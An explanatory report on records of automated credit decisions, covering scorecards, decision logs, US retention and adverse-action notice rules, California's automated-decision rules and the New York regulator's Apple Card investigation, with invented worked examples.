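# Records of automated lending decisions: who may see them and what applicants are told

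## What a lending decision record contains and who asks to see it

In automated lending, software decides, or helps decide, whether a person gets credit. Lenders have used statistical models for decades, mostly with data from credit bureaus, which collect people's borrowing and repayment histories. Many newer models use machine learning. FinRegLab, a US non-profit, reported in *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023) that lenders were using such models to decide applications from hundreds of thousands of consumers and small businesses every week.

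The lender's record of an automated decision contains the data that went into the model, the version of the model, the score, the result and usually the reasons given to the applicant. Applicants, employees, regulators and courts all have some claim to see parts of it. But the record often contains facts about people other than the applicant, and it can reveal how the lender's model works. Consumer credit law, data protection law and, in the European Union, the AI Act each set some of the rules on who may see what.

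### From application to notice

The applicant fills in a form with details such as income and employment. The lender's software fetches a credit report and reduces the form and the report to a small set of characteristics. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a US bank supervisor, explains the method to its examiners in *Scoring and Modeling* (2024), a manual chapter whose text dates from 2007. A characteristic is a question, such as how long the applicant has had credit, and an attribute is the answer. A scorecard is a table that assigns points to each attribute. The software adds up the points, and the lender grants credit if the total is at or above a cut-off score and refuses it otherwise. Some lenders have an employee decide applications that score within a certain band. Some also have rules for refusing an application outright, for instance after a bankruptcy.

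In the United States, a lender that refuses an application must either send an adverse action notice with the principal reasons or tell the applicant of the right to ask for them. Software usually picks the reasons from a list of reason codes, which are short standard statements of the factors that lowered a score.

The points are derived from data on past borrowers. According to the FDIC, a developer's sample normally includes at least 1,000 accounts that went well, 1,000 that went badly and about 750 rejected applicants, whose likely repayment the developer has to infer. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) describes the usual next step, in which the developer compares how common each attribute is among defaulters and among everyone else. If 30% of defaulters but only 10% of the others used more than 80% of their card limits,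 the logarithm of that ratio, ln(0.30/0.10), is about 1.1. A regression weights this figure against the other characteristics, and the developer rescales the result so that riskier attributes earn fewer points. Every applicant with 85% utilisation gets the same points for it, regardless of the rest of their file.

The lender should also record details that are easy to overlook, such as the date of the credit report and the cut-off score. The date matters because bureaus collect data at different times, so the same person can have slightly different scores at each. Lenders move the cut-off to keep losses on target, often without changing the model. A log with only the score and the model version could not show why a lender refused an applicant with a score of 610 in March but accepted one with the same score in May. *Auditable Decision Models with Learned Abstention and Real-Time Steering*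 (2026) likewise says of another kind of model that a reviewer has to reconstruct the threshold and policy in force at the time as well as the score.

### A worked refusal

In an invented example, a woman applies for a car loan with her partner. She starts with 300 points and earns the rest as follows.

| Characteristic | Her attribute | Points | Maximum | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card utilisation | 85% of limit in use | 40 | 150 | 110 |
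| Length of credit history | 3 years | 50 | 130 | 80 |
| Income | $62,000, joint | 120 | 150 | 30 |
| Missed payments | none | 100 | 100 | 0 |

Her total is 610, below the cut-off of 640, so the lender refuses the loan. Its reasons, ranked by points lost, are utilisation, length of history and income. Utilisation below 50% earns 75 points on this scorecard, 35 more than she got, and would have raised her total to 645, enough for approval. A statement like this, which names a change in the applicant's data that would have changed the result, is a counterfactual explanation. The ranking alone doesn't show that full marks on any one of the three characteristics, even income, would have made up the 30 points she was short.

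The ranking also depends on whom the lender compares her with. Ranking by points lost compares her with a perfect applicant. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US agency that writes the notice rules, describes two other methods in its *Comment for 1002.9*. A lender may compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average among people at or slightly above the passing score, or with the average among all applicants. Any other method must give results substantially similar to one of these. Suppose people who barely pass average 115 points for income, 60 for utilisation, 75 for history and 95 for missed payments, which makes 645 with the starting points. The applicant is 25 points behind on history, 20 behind on utilisation and 5 ahead on income, so history becomes the first reason and income drops off the list. A US lender that ranks by points lost would need to check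 its rankings against averages like these before relying on those rankings.

Sudjianto and Burakov found the same effect in a simulation with a machine-learning model. They compared one applicant with two groups, keeping the model and the applicant's file the same. The applicant had a recent serious delinquency and revolving credit utilisation of 53%. Delinquency was the leading reason when the comparison group was a broad sample of people who had just passed. Revolving credit became the leading reason when the group was passing applicants with more similar payment histories, whose utilisation averaged 27%.

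In a machine-learning model, the effects of individual factors may also not simply add together. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, describe a hypothetical case in which a short credit history and high utilisation raise the log-odds of default by 4, but only in combination. A delinquency adds 3 on its own, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. One common method splits the joint effect equally, assigning 2 to each factor, so a notice with two reasons lists the delinquency and the inquiries. Yet correcting either the short history or the high utilisation would have removed the whole 4. If the utilisation figure was a credit bureau's mistake, the notice gives the applicant no reason to check it.

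### The log entry

When the lender's software scores or decides an application, it records the case in a decision log. The entry for the invented applicant might look like this:

| Field | Entry | Whom or what it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Application and time | no. 1047, 3 March 2026, 10:42 | applicant |
| Applicant's income | $44,000 | applicant |
| Co-applicant's income | $18,000 | another person |
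| Joint income | $62,000 | applicant and another person |
| Employee who checked the payslips | staff no. 318 | another person |
| Credit report | bureau's name, 2 March 2026 | applicant |
| Card balance and limit | $8,500 of $10,000, or 85% | applicant |
| Length of credit history | 3 years | applicant |
| Missed payments | none | applicant |
| Model version | scorecard 4.2 | model |
| Points | 300 + 40 + 50 + 120 + 100 | applicant and model |
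| Score | 610 | applicant |
| Cut-off and policy version | 640, policy 12 | model |
| Result | refused, no human override | applicant |
| Reasons | utilisation, history, income | applicant and model |
| Method for ranking reasons | points below maximum | model |
| Notice | sent 4 March 2026 | applicant |

In EU data protection law, personal data means any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. That covers most of these rows, including the score and the salary, and the staff number is personal data about the employee. The lender is the controller, the organisation that decides why and how the data are used, so it must answer requests for them. It may regard the points and the cut-off as a trade secret, meaning information that has commercial value because it is secret and that its holder takes reasonable steps to protect. One entry reveals only the starting points and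 four cells of the scorecard. But if each characteristic had six bands, six applicants who between them fell into every band could pool their entries and reconstruct the whole scorecard.

A log can hold much less than this. *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) proposes a general format in which every entry must have ten fields. These include an identifier, the time, the output and whether a person overrode it, but not the inputs or the model version. An entry with only those ten fields would show that the lender refused her at 10:42, but not why. Solozobov reserves the full set of fields for high-stakes decisions. The format also replaces personal inputs with hashes, which are codes that a computer derives from the original values. A checker can use a hash to confirm that a figure stored elsewhere is the original one, but can't read the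 figure directly from the hash, so a lender that wants to show applicants their data must also keep the raw values.

Those raw values can decide the case. The FDIC warns that when a bank does not report a card's limit, the scoring model may use the highest past balance instead, which can inflate utilisation. Suppose the applicant's real limit is $20,000, and the recorded $10,000 is the most she has ever owed. Her utilisation is then 42.5%, which earns 75 points, and she should have got the loan. The row with the balance and the limit would reveal the mistake, at least to her, but a notice that names "card utilisation" would not.

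### Other records, and the difference between a copy and an explanation

An access log records who opened a person's data, when and for what purpose. If an employee at another branch looks up an applicant out of curiosity in June, the lookup adds an entry to the access log but doesn't change her decision log from March. Model documentation covers the model as a whole rather than any particular applicant, including the development sample, the choice of variables, the tests and the model's known limits. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) describes a model inventory and adequate documentation as sound practice, chiefly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, but sets no enforceable standard. The decision log, access log and model documentation together form the audit trail, which lets someone reconstruct a past decision.

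*Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) points out that many systems log enough to replay a decision but too little to judge whether the model was fit for its purpose. For example, an applicant's entry may show a cut-off of 640, while the reason for choosing 640 rather than 620 belongs in the model's documentation. A reviewer who has only the entry can check the arithmetic correctly and still miss a problem with the model.

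A complete record can still be false. In *Record Sufficiency*, Brandes (2026) proposes that a reader who has only the record and the items it cites should be able to explain a decision, see its limits, re-derive it and challenge it, and that the record should also be true. Software can check some of the first requirement but not the second. In Brandes's tests on synthetic records, a false record passed every check. Timing also matters, because a reader cannot tell reasons written down after the decision from a rationalisation.

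People who ask to see a record may want a copy or an explanation. A copy would give the applicant the rows themselves, while an explanation would tell her how the rows led to a refusal, for instance that her card balance counted most against her and that utilisation below 50% would have changed the result. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026), which takes credit scoring as its example, argues that source code, weights and raw scores would still leave ordinary people without knowledge they could act on. That is probably right about code and weights but less convincing about inputs, because an explanation faithful to the model would have repeated the wrong 85% that the model used. In the EU, the right of access covers the person's data and, for certain automated decisions, an explanation, which *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes from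 the algorithm itself.

### Who asks, and for what

The applicant has the most direct interest in the record. Shanklin and colleagues find two purposes behind the American notices. Lenders who must explain themselves are less likely to discriminate, and applicants can correct errors or improve their position. To do so, an applicant needs her inputs and the reasons for the decision, and ideally what change would have altered it. Front-line staff need much the same information because they take her call, but they have little use for the points table.

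Compliance staff look across many applications to check whether the notices match the log and whether refusals fall more heavily on one group than another. How much they can find depends on which outputs they can see. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) distinguishes auditors who see only decisions from those who see scores or logits, the log-odds behind the scores. A list of refusals doesn't show that one applicant had 610 points and another had 639. The Federal Reserve expects internal audit to evaluate whether the bank's controls are rigorous and effective, and generally not to repeat the work of developers and validators. For that evaluation, the documentation and the access log are at least as useful as individual decisions.

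Regulators use the records to check what a lender says about its practices, and they can have broader powers of access than anyone else. Under the AI Act, for example, market surveillance authorities can get access to source code. A court usually considers a single dispute. It may have to decide whether the stated reasons were the real ones and, if the lender claims secrecy, how much the applicant may see.

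The outside scoring company both asks for records and withholds them. It needs inputs and repayment results to test whether its model still ranks borrowers correctly, but the Federal Reserve acknowledges that the company may keep its code, data or method from the bank that uses the model. According to the FDIC, a vendor that will not share its formulas typically supplies validation reports from independent parties instead. The lender then cannot show anyone the full audit trail, because it does not have it.

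### How much to open

The case for full access inside the firm is that errors can arise outside the model. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) argues that they often start in the purpose a firm uses the model for or the assumptions around it, and that an incomplete record can send investigators to the wrong place. The unreported card limit is one such error, and a reviewer who saw only the scorecard would find nothing wrong with it. This argument supports giving some independent people in the firm access to everything, but it gives no reason to let every employee open every file.

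Lenders can argue that applicants would game the system if they were told more. *Artificial Intelligence and Financial Services* (2025), a handbook chapter, observes that a lender has little incentive to disclose a strong predictor that applicants can manipulate, such as a finance app or a dating app on their phones. If a signal takes no effort to imitate, everybody sends it and it becomes worthless. This is a fair worry about phone apps but a weak one about card debt. To get below 50%, the applicant has to clear more than $3,500, and although she could move the debt to a lender that does not report to the bureau, most people who pay off a card really do owe less. Withholding information also has drawbacks for borrowers. The chapter describes some who feel compelled to hand over their data without knowing which of it counts, and who start to watch their own behaviour online.

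Cobbe and colleagues warn that too much detail may hide what matters, intentionally or not, and that indiscriminate recording creates its own privacy risks. The CFPB considers giving an applicant more than four reasons unlikely to help. This favours a short notice, but it doesn't justify refusing the longer entry to an applicant who asks for it.

Other people's data and trade secrets raise harder problems, mostly in the rows of the log entry that concern two parties at once. The lender can remove the staff number without disadvantaging the applicant. Removing her partner's $18,000 doesn't conceal it if the joint income stays in, because she can subtract her own income from the total. The row of points, which would let her check the lender's arithmetic, is both information about her and part of the scorecard.

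## What United States lenders must keep and tell refused applicants

Under US law, a lender must give a refused applicant a short notice with reasons, but the applicant has no general right to see the lender's record. The lender must keep much of that record for a fixed time so that examiners, and sometimes courts, can check it. Regulation B sets out both duties. It implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974, which bans discrimination in lending on grounds such as race, sex, marital status and age.

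The CFPB took over the rules from the Federal Reserve with *Equal Credit Opportunity (Regulation B)* (2011). Its latest amendments to them took effect on 21 July 2026, according to *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), a report to Congress by the GAO, the federal audit office. The amendments removed liability for disparate impact, which is disproportionate harm to a protected group from a neutral rule, but left in place the duties to keep records and give reasons.

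### What lenders must keep, and for how long

A lender that refuses consumer credit must keep the file for 25 months after it notifies the applicant. The CFPB's *§ 1002.12 Record retention* requires the file to include the application, any other "written or recorded information used in evaluating" it, copies of the notice and the reasons, and any written statement in which the applicant alleges a violation. For most home loans, but not for car loans, the lender must also ask for the applicant's race, ethnicity, sex, marital status and age, and keep the answers, so that regulators can look for discrimination.

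The periods for other records differ:

| Record | Retention period |
|---|---|
| Consumer credit application | 25 months after the notice |
| Business credit, applicant with revenue of $1 million or less | 12 months after the notice |
| Business credit, applicant with revenue above $1 million; trade credit | 60 days after the notice, or 12 months if the applicant asks in writing within that time for the reasons or for the lender to keep the records |
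| Application that needs no notice, for instance because the applicant withdrew it | 25 months after the lender receives it (12 for most business credit) |
| Voluntary self-test for discrimination, which regulators and plaintiffs often cannot demand | 25 months after the test |

An applicant may never know some of these records exist. Suppose a car dealer sends her application to five lenders and she accepts an offer from one. The other four need not tell her what they decided, but they must still keep the information they hold about her.

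A lender must keep records for longer if it knows that an agency is investigating it or has begun enforcement proceedings over a suspected violation, or if an applicant has served it with a lawsuit. It must then keep them until the matter ends, unless the agency or court allows it to delete them earlier. A complaint to an agency does not extend the 25 months if the lender has heard nothing about it.

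This leaves a gap for applicants who are slow to suspect discrimination. The Act gives them five years from the violation to sue (*Equal Credit Opportunity*, 2021). Before the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 they had two years, which the 25-month retention period just covered. The retention period did not change when Congress lengthened the time limit. The lender in the worked example sent its notice on 4 March 2026, so it may delete the file on 4 April 2028. The applicant can sue for almost three more years, until March 2031, but the lender may no longer have a record of the decision. Complaining to the lender would not extend the retention period, because the lender has to keep the complaint only as long as the rest of the file.

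A lender that breaks these rules is liable for the applicant's losses and up to $10,000 in punitive damages in an individual case. However, according to the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)*, losing a record through a mechanical, electronic or clerical error isn't a violation if the lender shows that the error was unintentional and happened despite reasonable precautions.

The file may also contain facts that the lender must not use. If an applicant mentions her religion in a letter, or a credit bureau supplies something the lender did not ask for, the lender may keep the information but must not let it influence the decision. An examiner who finds such a fact in the file therefore needs to know which fields the model used.

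For small-business loans, Regulation B also restricts who inside the firm may see part of the record. Lenders that make at least 1,000 such loans a year must ask about the race, ethnicity and sex of the business's main owners. Employees who help decide the application must not see the answers, unless the lender finds that it cannot feasibly withhold them and tells the applicant so. These lenders report data on their applications to the CFPB, but the agency removed the reasons for refusal from the reporting requirements in May 2026, according to its summary of Regulation B.

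### The minimum for automated decisions

The CFPB's official *Comment for 1002.12* explains how the retention rule applies to lenders that use computers. A lender need not keep a paper copy of a document, such as an adverse action notice, if it can regenerate all pertinent information in time for an examination (comment 12(b)-1). A lender that types items from a written application into a system and decides mechanically, using only those items, may keep just the information it entered and throw away the rest of the application (comment 12(b)-2).

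The comments also mention carbon copies and microfiche, and they fit a clerk working at a terminal better than a model that draws on several databases. They still matter because the Act protects a lender that follows an official interpretation in good faith, even if a court later finds the interpretation invalid.

For the car loan, the lender might keep only the four inputs to its scorecard: joint income, card utilisation, length of credit history and missed payments. Three of these came from the credit report rather than the application form, so comment 12(b)-2 may not strictly apply to them. The lender still has to keep them because they are recorded information it used in evaluating the application.

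What the lender must keep depends on what was entered into the system. If the software received the card balance and limit and calculated the percentage, the lender must keep both figures. If another program supplied the 85%, the lender might keep only that, and a reviewer could not tell from the file that the limit was wrong. Similarly, if an employee added up the two salaries and typed in $62,000, the lender could discard the form that listed them.

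A score is arguably recorded information that the lender used in evaluating the application, so a cautious lender would keep it. But nobody enters a score into the system, and a lender that relies on comment 12(b)-2 could argue that keeping the inputs is enough. The case for having to keep the model version, which nobody enters either, is weaker because the version describes the lender's software rather than the applicant.

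Suppose an examiner has the notice, but no documents on the model beyond those in the left-hand column:

| What the lender kept | Can the examiner recompute the 610 points? | Can the examiner check the refusal? | Can the examiner check the reasons? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | no | no | only that the model had these factors |
| Inputs and score | no | no, without the cut-off | only that the model had these factors |
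| Inputs and model version, with scorecard 4.2 itself | yes | no, without the cut-off | yes, if the lender ranked them by points lost |
| Inputs, model version with scorecard, score and cut-off | yes | yes | yes, if the lender ranked them by points lost |

To check the reasons by either of the methods that the CFPB describes, the examiner would also need the average points of other applicants.

Losing the model version is worse than losing the score, because an examiner who has the inputs and the right scorecard can recalculate the score. A different scorecard can produce a different decision from the same inputs. Suppose the lender has since introduced scorecard 4.3, which gives 55 points rather than 40 for utilisation of 85%, and 70 rather than 50 for three years of history. An examiner who used it with the old inputs would get 645 points and conclude that the lender should have approved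 the loan. The original score is still worth keeping. If a software fault on 3 March 2026 had led the lender to record 601 points, an examiner who recalculated the score would discover the fault only by comparing the result with the recorded score.

A lender that plans to regenerate its notices has the same problem if it kept neither the notice nor the reasons. It must rerun the old model and rank the factors by the old method, or the new notice may differ from the one the applicant received. So in practice, a lender that relies on both comments needs the model version, although neither comment mentions it.

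An examiner who has only the inputs can still compare applicants. If the lender refused one applicant and on the same day accepted another with the same income, utilisation and history, either the software made a mistake or something outside those inputs affected the decision. The FDIC's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA)*, another chapter of its manual for bank examiners, reports that reviews of technical compliance with Regulation B have uncovered substantive discrimination. But if a model has hundreds of inputs, an examiner may find few applicants similar enough to compare.

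Regulation B requires model documentation only indirectly. A lender may use age in credit scoring only if the system is "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound", and even then may not count old age against an applicant. The lender or its supplier must build the system from data on creditworthy and non-creditworthy applicants, validate it statistically and revalidate it periodically. The retention rule sets no period for keeping the validation records, but a lender that deleted them would struggle to show that its system qualifies.

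### What the notice must contain

A lender has 30 days after receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision, according to the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*. An application is complete once the lender has everything it normally considers, including the credit report. The notice must include the decision, the lender's name and address, the agency that supervises the lender, and a standard paragraph on the applicant's rights under ECOA. It must also contain either the specific reasons or a statement that the applicant can ask for them.

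If the lender does not give its reasons straight away, the applicant has 60 days to ask for them and the lender then has 30 days to answer. For an application completed on 3 March, the notice could arrive on 2 April, the request on 1 June and the reasons on 1 July. By then the bureau's file may differ considerably from the one the lender used.

Some applicants get less than this. If an applicant accepts the lender's offer of a smaller loan, Regulation B does not treat the decision as adverse action, and the lender need not give reasons. When two people apply together, the lender need only notify one of them, so the other might never receive a notice even if the lender counted that person's income. A lender that received no more than 150 applications in the previous year may give its notice and reasons orally.

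A lender must give specific reasons for a refusal. It may not simply write that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or did not meet its internal standards. According to the CFPB, the lender must name factors that the system actually scored and may not leave out a principal reason. If "age of automobile" was a principal reason, for instance, the lender must disclose it, even if the applicant can't see how it relates to repaying a loan. The regulation does not set a number of reasons, and the advice that more than four are unlikely to help is not a limit.

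The lender does not have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". The applicant can often guess the reason, but "income" could mean that she earns too little or that her income varies too much, and she can't tell from "card utilisation" how much of her limit she may use.

The reasons a lender must give also depend on which part of the process led to the refusal. If the lender refused the applicant because of her scorecard result, the reasons must come from the scorecard. If she passed the scorecard but an employee then refused her, the reasons must come from the employee's review. If her score fell in a band that the lender refers to an employee, and she was then refused, the reasons must come from both. If the lender has a rule of refusing everyone with a bankruptcy and refuses her under it,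 the notice must name the bankruptcy. A reviewer could not tell which of these cases applied from a log that recorded only "refused".

### A notice for the worked application

The lender in the worked example could comply with a notice like this, provided that its ranking of the reasons is acceptable:

> (Lender's name and address)
>
> 4 March 2026
>
> Application no. 1047
>
> We have refused your application for a car loan. The principal reasons are:
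>
> - card utilisation
> - length of credit history
> - income
>
> (Standard paragraph on the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, with the name and address of the supervising agency)
>
> We based our decision partly on a credit report from (bureau's name, address and toll-free telephone number). The bureau did not make the decision and cannot give you the specific reasons for it. You can get a free copy of your report if you ask the bureau within 60 days. You can also dispute any information in it that is wrong or incomplete.

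The last paragraph is there because of the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), which governs credit bureaus and the firms that use their reports. Compared with the log entry, the notice omits:

- both salaries and the joint income
- the card balance and limit, and the resulting 85%
- the three years of credit history and the absence of missed payments
- the date of the credit report and the time of the decision
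- the scorecard and policy versions
- the points for each characteristic, the score of 610 and the cut-off of 640
- the method for ranking the reasons
- the staff number, and the fact that no employee overrode the result

The applicant therefore can't see that she was only 30 points short, or that using less than half her card limit would have been enough. She also can't check whether the lender chose the right reasons, because she has neither the log nor the averages. An examiner with both could see that, by the average points assumed earlier, income should not be on the list and length of history should come first.

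### What the withdrawn circulars changed

The CFPB addressed such notices in two circulars. It said in Circular 2022-03 that a lender using a complex algorithm still had to give specific reasons for a refusal, and in Circular 2023-03 that a lender could not pick a reason from a sample form if it was not the real one. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025.

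They were among 67 guidance documents that the agency withdrew that day, according to the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025), which publishes legal guides for consumers' lawyers. The agency did not criticise any particular document. It said that guidance outside formal regulations burdened industry, that it now preferred to avoid such guidance, and that it was reducing its enforcement. It would review the documents and might reissue some, but did not intend to prioritise enforcing them in the meantime.

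The NCLC is right that the agency left the statutes, regulations and official comments unchanged, though it has some reason to play down the withdrawal because it wants lawyers to keep using the withdrawn documents. The circulars interpreted duties that already existed. Suppose a lender's model refuses an applicant because of where she shops, and the lender writes "insufficient income" because that is the nearest reason on its form. The notice still breaks the rule that reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The regulation also has no exception for lenders that cannot work out which factors their model used.

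Only the CFPB's explicit application of these duties to AI lapsed, along with the prospect that it would enforce that reading. Courts can still find the circulars' reasoning persuasive, and bank supervisors and the Federal Trade Commission also enforce ECOA. But applicants will find it hard to detect a false reason without the log, so reduced CFPB enforcement probably matters more to them than the loss of the circulars' legal arguments.

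### Credit scores and the bureau's file

If a lender refuses an applicant based partly on a credit report and used a credit score in the decision, the FCRA also requires it to disclose the score, the range of possible scores, the date of the score and who supplied it (U.S. Code, § 1681m). The lender must also list up to four key factors that lowered the score, or five if the number of recent credit inquiries is one of them.

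It isn't clear whether the car lender's 610 is a credit score in this sense. The U.S. Code's *§ 1681g. Disclosures to consumers* defines a credit score as a number from a statistical model that a lender uses to predict credit behaviour such as default. The 610 fits that description, but the definition excludes "other elements of the underwriting process", and the 610 includes points for income, which did not come from the credit report. If the lender must disclose the score, the applicant would learn that she had 610 on a scale from 300 to 830, assuming the worst attributes on the scorecard earn no points. She would not learn that she needed 640, because the law requires lenders to disclose the range but not the cut-off.

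Many lenders instead buy a score from a bureau and use it alongside other data. The key factors then explain only that score, which may have little to do with the refusal. An applicant might have a score of 700, lowered mainly by recent inquiries, and be refused because of her income. The CFPB therefore does not accept a list of key factors in place of the reasons that ECOA requires.

The FCRA also covers some cases in which Regulation B does not require lenders to give reasons. If an applicant's credit report leads a lender to give her a loan on materially worse terms than many other customers get, the lender must send her a notice with her credit score and the name of the bureau. If a lender refuses credit because of information from someone other than a bureau, such as an employer, the applicant can ask in writing what kind of information it was.

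The bureau must show people much more than the lender does. On request, it must disclose everything in a person's file except scores, which she can request separately, and it must generally disclose the sources of the information. It must also name everyone who obtained a report on her in the past year, or in the past two years if the report was for employment. This list resembles an access log, but it names firms rather than the employees who opened the report. The applicant has no comparable right to learn who opened her file at the lender.

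Seeing the bureau's file could help the car-loan applicant trace the card-limit mistake described earlier. The notice names card utilisation, so she might order her free report, see that the card has no limit listed, and dispute the entry. But the report would not show that the model had replaced the missing limit with her highest balance. It would also reflect her file on the day of her request, not on 2 March, when the lender obtained it. Even if the bureau corrects the entry, the notice rules do not oblige the lender to reconsider her application.

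### When applicants can see the lender's file

The rule that applicants cannot see the lender's own record has a few exceptions. Under ECOA, a lender must give an applicant for a first mortgage a copy of every written valuation of the home, including estimates by automated valuation models, even if it refuses the loan. The applicant still cannot see how a model scored her. This difference makes some practical sense, since a valuation reveals little about how the lender selects borrowers, but the requirement shows that Congress has been willing to give applicants a model's output.

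Victims of identity theft can get application files that genuine applicants cannot. If a thief took out a loan in someone's name, the lender must give the victim a free copy of the application and transaction records within 30 days of a written request. The victim must prove her identity and usually supply a police report and an affidavit. The NCLC explains that existing customers can also demand certain documents, such as their credit card agreement. Those documents describe the account, not the decision to open it.

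An applicant who sues has the best chance of seeing the scorecard. ECOA expressly leaves courts free to order a lender to disclose its standards for granting credit under the usual rules of discovery, the process in which the parties obtain evidence from each other. But the applicant must first have enough of a case to reach discovery, and a notice of three short phrases gives her little to support one.

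### California's access right and its financial exemption

California will soon give people more access to information about automated decisions in general. According to the law firm Alston & Bird (2025), the state's new privacy regulations require businesses to tell people when they use automated technology for a significant decision, and to offer them access to information about it and a way to opt out. The regulations took effect on 1 January 2026, but businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply with this part, according to *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025) from the state's privacy agency, the CPPA.

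On their face, the rules cover the car loan. Manatt's *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits*, another law firm's guide, counts refusing a loan as a significant decision. The technology must also replace or substantially replace human decision-making, according to the CPPA's replies to public comments, and no employee made or reviewed the decision to refuse this loan.

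But California's privacy law exempts personal information covered by the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a federal law that restricts how financial firms disclose their customers' information. Almost everything in the log about the applicant came from her loan application or credit report, so the lender has a strong argument that the exemption applies to it.

The exemption applies to data, not to whole companies. Capco's *California's new automated decisionmaking technology rules*, a consultancy's guide for financial firms, warns that the exemption offers less protection when a firm combines different kinds of data. A lender that also scored how applicants browsed its website before applying might have to give access to that part. Capco advises firms on such rules and may have an interest in reading them broadly, but if a single score combines exempt and non-exempt data, it isn't clear whether the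 lender must explain the whole score, only the part based on browsing, or nothing.

The limit comes from California's own exemption, not from federal credit law, because Regulation B leaves state laws in force if they protect applicants better. The state's rules also cover employees and job applicants, whose data usually has nothing to do with a financial product. From January 2027, a bank that uses software to reject both job candidates and borrowers may therefore have to explain the decision to the candidates while sending the borrowers only the federal notice.

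## The Apple Card investigation: reasons shown to the regulator but not to customers

A lender must give reasons when it refuses credit, but a customer who gets a card with a very low limit may never learn why the limit is low. This gap was central to a dispute over the Apple Card, which Apple and Goldman Sachs launched in the United States in August 2019. Apple advertised the card as "created by Apple, not a bank", but Goldman set the credit policy, made the lending decisions and ran customer service. The fullest account is the *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) by the New York State Department of Financial Services (DFS), which supervises banks and insurers in the state, including the Goldman subsidiary that issued the card.

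### The complaint

On 7 November 2019, the software entrepreneur David Heinemeier Hansson began posting on Twitter about the card. Goldman had offered him a credit limit 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns and lived in a community property state, where spouses generally share ownership of what they acquire during the marriage. He blamed sex discrimination. A customer service agent could not explain the algorithm or the difference between the limits. Goldman also made new customers wait six months for a higher limit.

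His wife, Jamie Heinemeier Hansson, published her own account, *About the Apple Card* (2019), four days later. She wrote that agents had told her "It's just the algorithm" and "It's just your credit score". She had a higher credit score and a far longer US credit history than her husband, and had never paid late. A manager then raised her limit to match his, again without a real explanation.

Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak reported a similar difference. His wife, Janet Hill, had a credit limit one-tenth of his, according to Myers West, a researcher at the AI Now Institute. Goldman reviewed both couples' files again, raised both women's limits within days and dropped the six-month wait. DFS opened an investigation the same month. A DFS spokesman said an algorithm with discriminatory results would break New York law even if the discrimination was unintentional, as quoted in PYMNTS's *Goldman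 Denies Discriminatory Apple Card Practices, Says It Will Reassess Limits*.

### What the regulator obtained

DFS reviewed several thousand pages of records and written answers from the two companies, met their representatives, and interviewed witnesses and applicants who had complained. It also obtained underwriting data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants from the card's launch to the first complaints. Customers had seen only their own results and sometimes a spouse's.

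The investigators also looked at a programme that used data from outside applicants' credit files. For some months after the launch, Goldman offered certain applicants with little or no credit history a second chance if they let Apple share their past device purchases and the payment methods on their accounts. Those it accepted received a credit limit of at most $2,500. Goldman ended the programme when it found that the data did not make its decisions more accurate. DFS found no violation in the programme. A reviewer would need Apple's data as well as the credit report to reconstruct one of these decisions.

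DFS then asked Goldman to explain its decisions about the people who had complained to DFS. Goldman identified the factors in every case, such as credit score, debts, income, card utilisation and missed payments. The decisions appeared to follow the bank's credit policy, and none of the factors was unlawful. DFS did not say whether Goldman had recorded these reasons when it made the decisions or worked them out afterwards.

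Many of the couples had assumed that sharing their finances entitled them to equal terms, but their credit files typically differed. One spouse might be the only one named on the mortgage, or might have several cards while the other had one. The Apple Card also did not allow authorised users (people who may spend on someone else's account without being assessed themselves), so each spouse who wanted to use the card had to apply separately.

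### What the regression compared

DFS tested the data with a regression, a statistical method that estimates how one factor relates to a result when the other factors stay the same. A simple version for credit limits would be:

limit = a + b × woman + c × credit score + d × income + e × debt

Here "woman" is 1 for women and 0 for men, so b is the estimated difference in credit limit between a woman and a man with the same score, income and debt. If b were −$500, women's limits would be $500 lower than those of comparable men. DFS did not publish its equation or its estimates. It concluded that women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes, and that the data did not show a violation of fair lending law.

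With so many applicants, chance is unlikely to have hidden a large average difference. How DFS identified the women matters more. Goldman said it had no information on applicants' gender, as RAND's *Did No One Audit the Apple Card Algorithm?* (2019) noted. If so, the analysts would have had to infer it, perhaps from first names, and mistakes in doing so make a difference look smaller. For example, if half the applicants were women, the true difference was $1,000 and the analysts put 10% of each sex in the wrong group, they would measure a difference of $800.

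A regression can also miss bias in the characteristics that it holds constant. In this invented example, the lender sets limits purely by the length of the credit file:

| | Share with a long file | Limit with a long file | Limit with a short file | Average limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 60% | $10,000 | $4,000 | $7,600 |
| Women | 40% | $10,000 | $4,000 | $6,400 |

A regression that includes file length would find no difference between the sexes, although women's limits are $1,200 lower on average. That may be fair if people with short files default more often. But if many of these women have paid half of a mortgage in their husband's name, their files make them look less reliable than they are, and the lender treats them like men who have never had a mortgage. An analyst could detect this by checking whether women default less often than men with similar files, but DFS reported no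 such check.

DFS acknowledged that income, assets and credit history, though lawful factors, often reflect past discrimination. It gave the example of payday lenders, who typically don't report repaid loans to credit bureaus. Unpaid loans frequently do appear in credit reports, so payday borrowing can lower a borrower's credit score but typically doesn't raise it. Although DFS found no unlawful discrimination by Goldman, it said this did not rule out a systemic problem of unequal access to credit.

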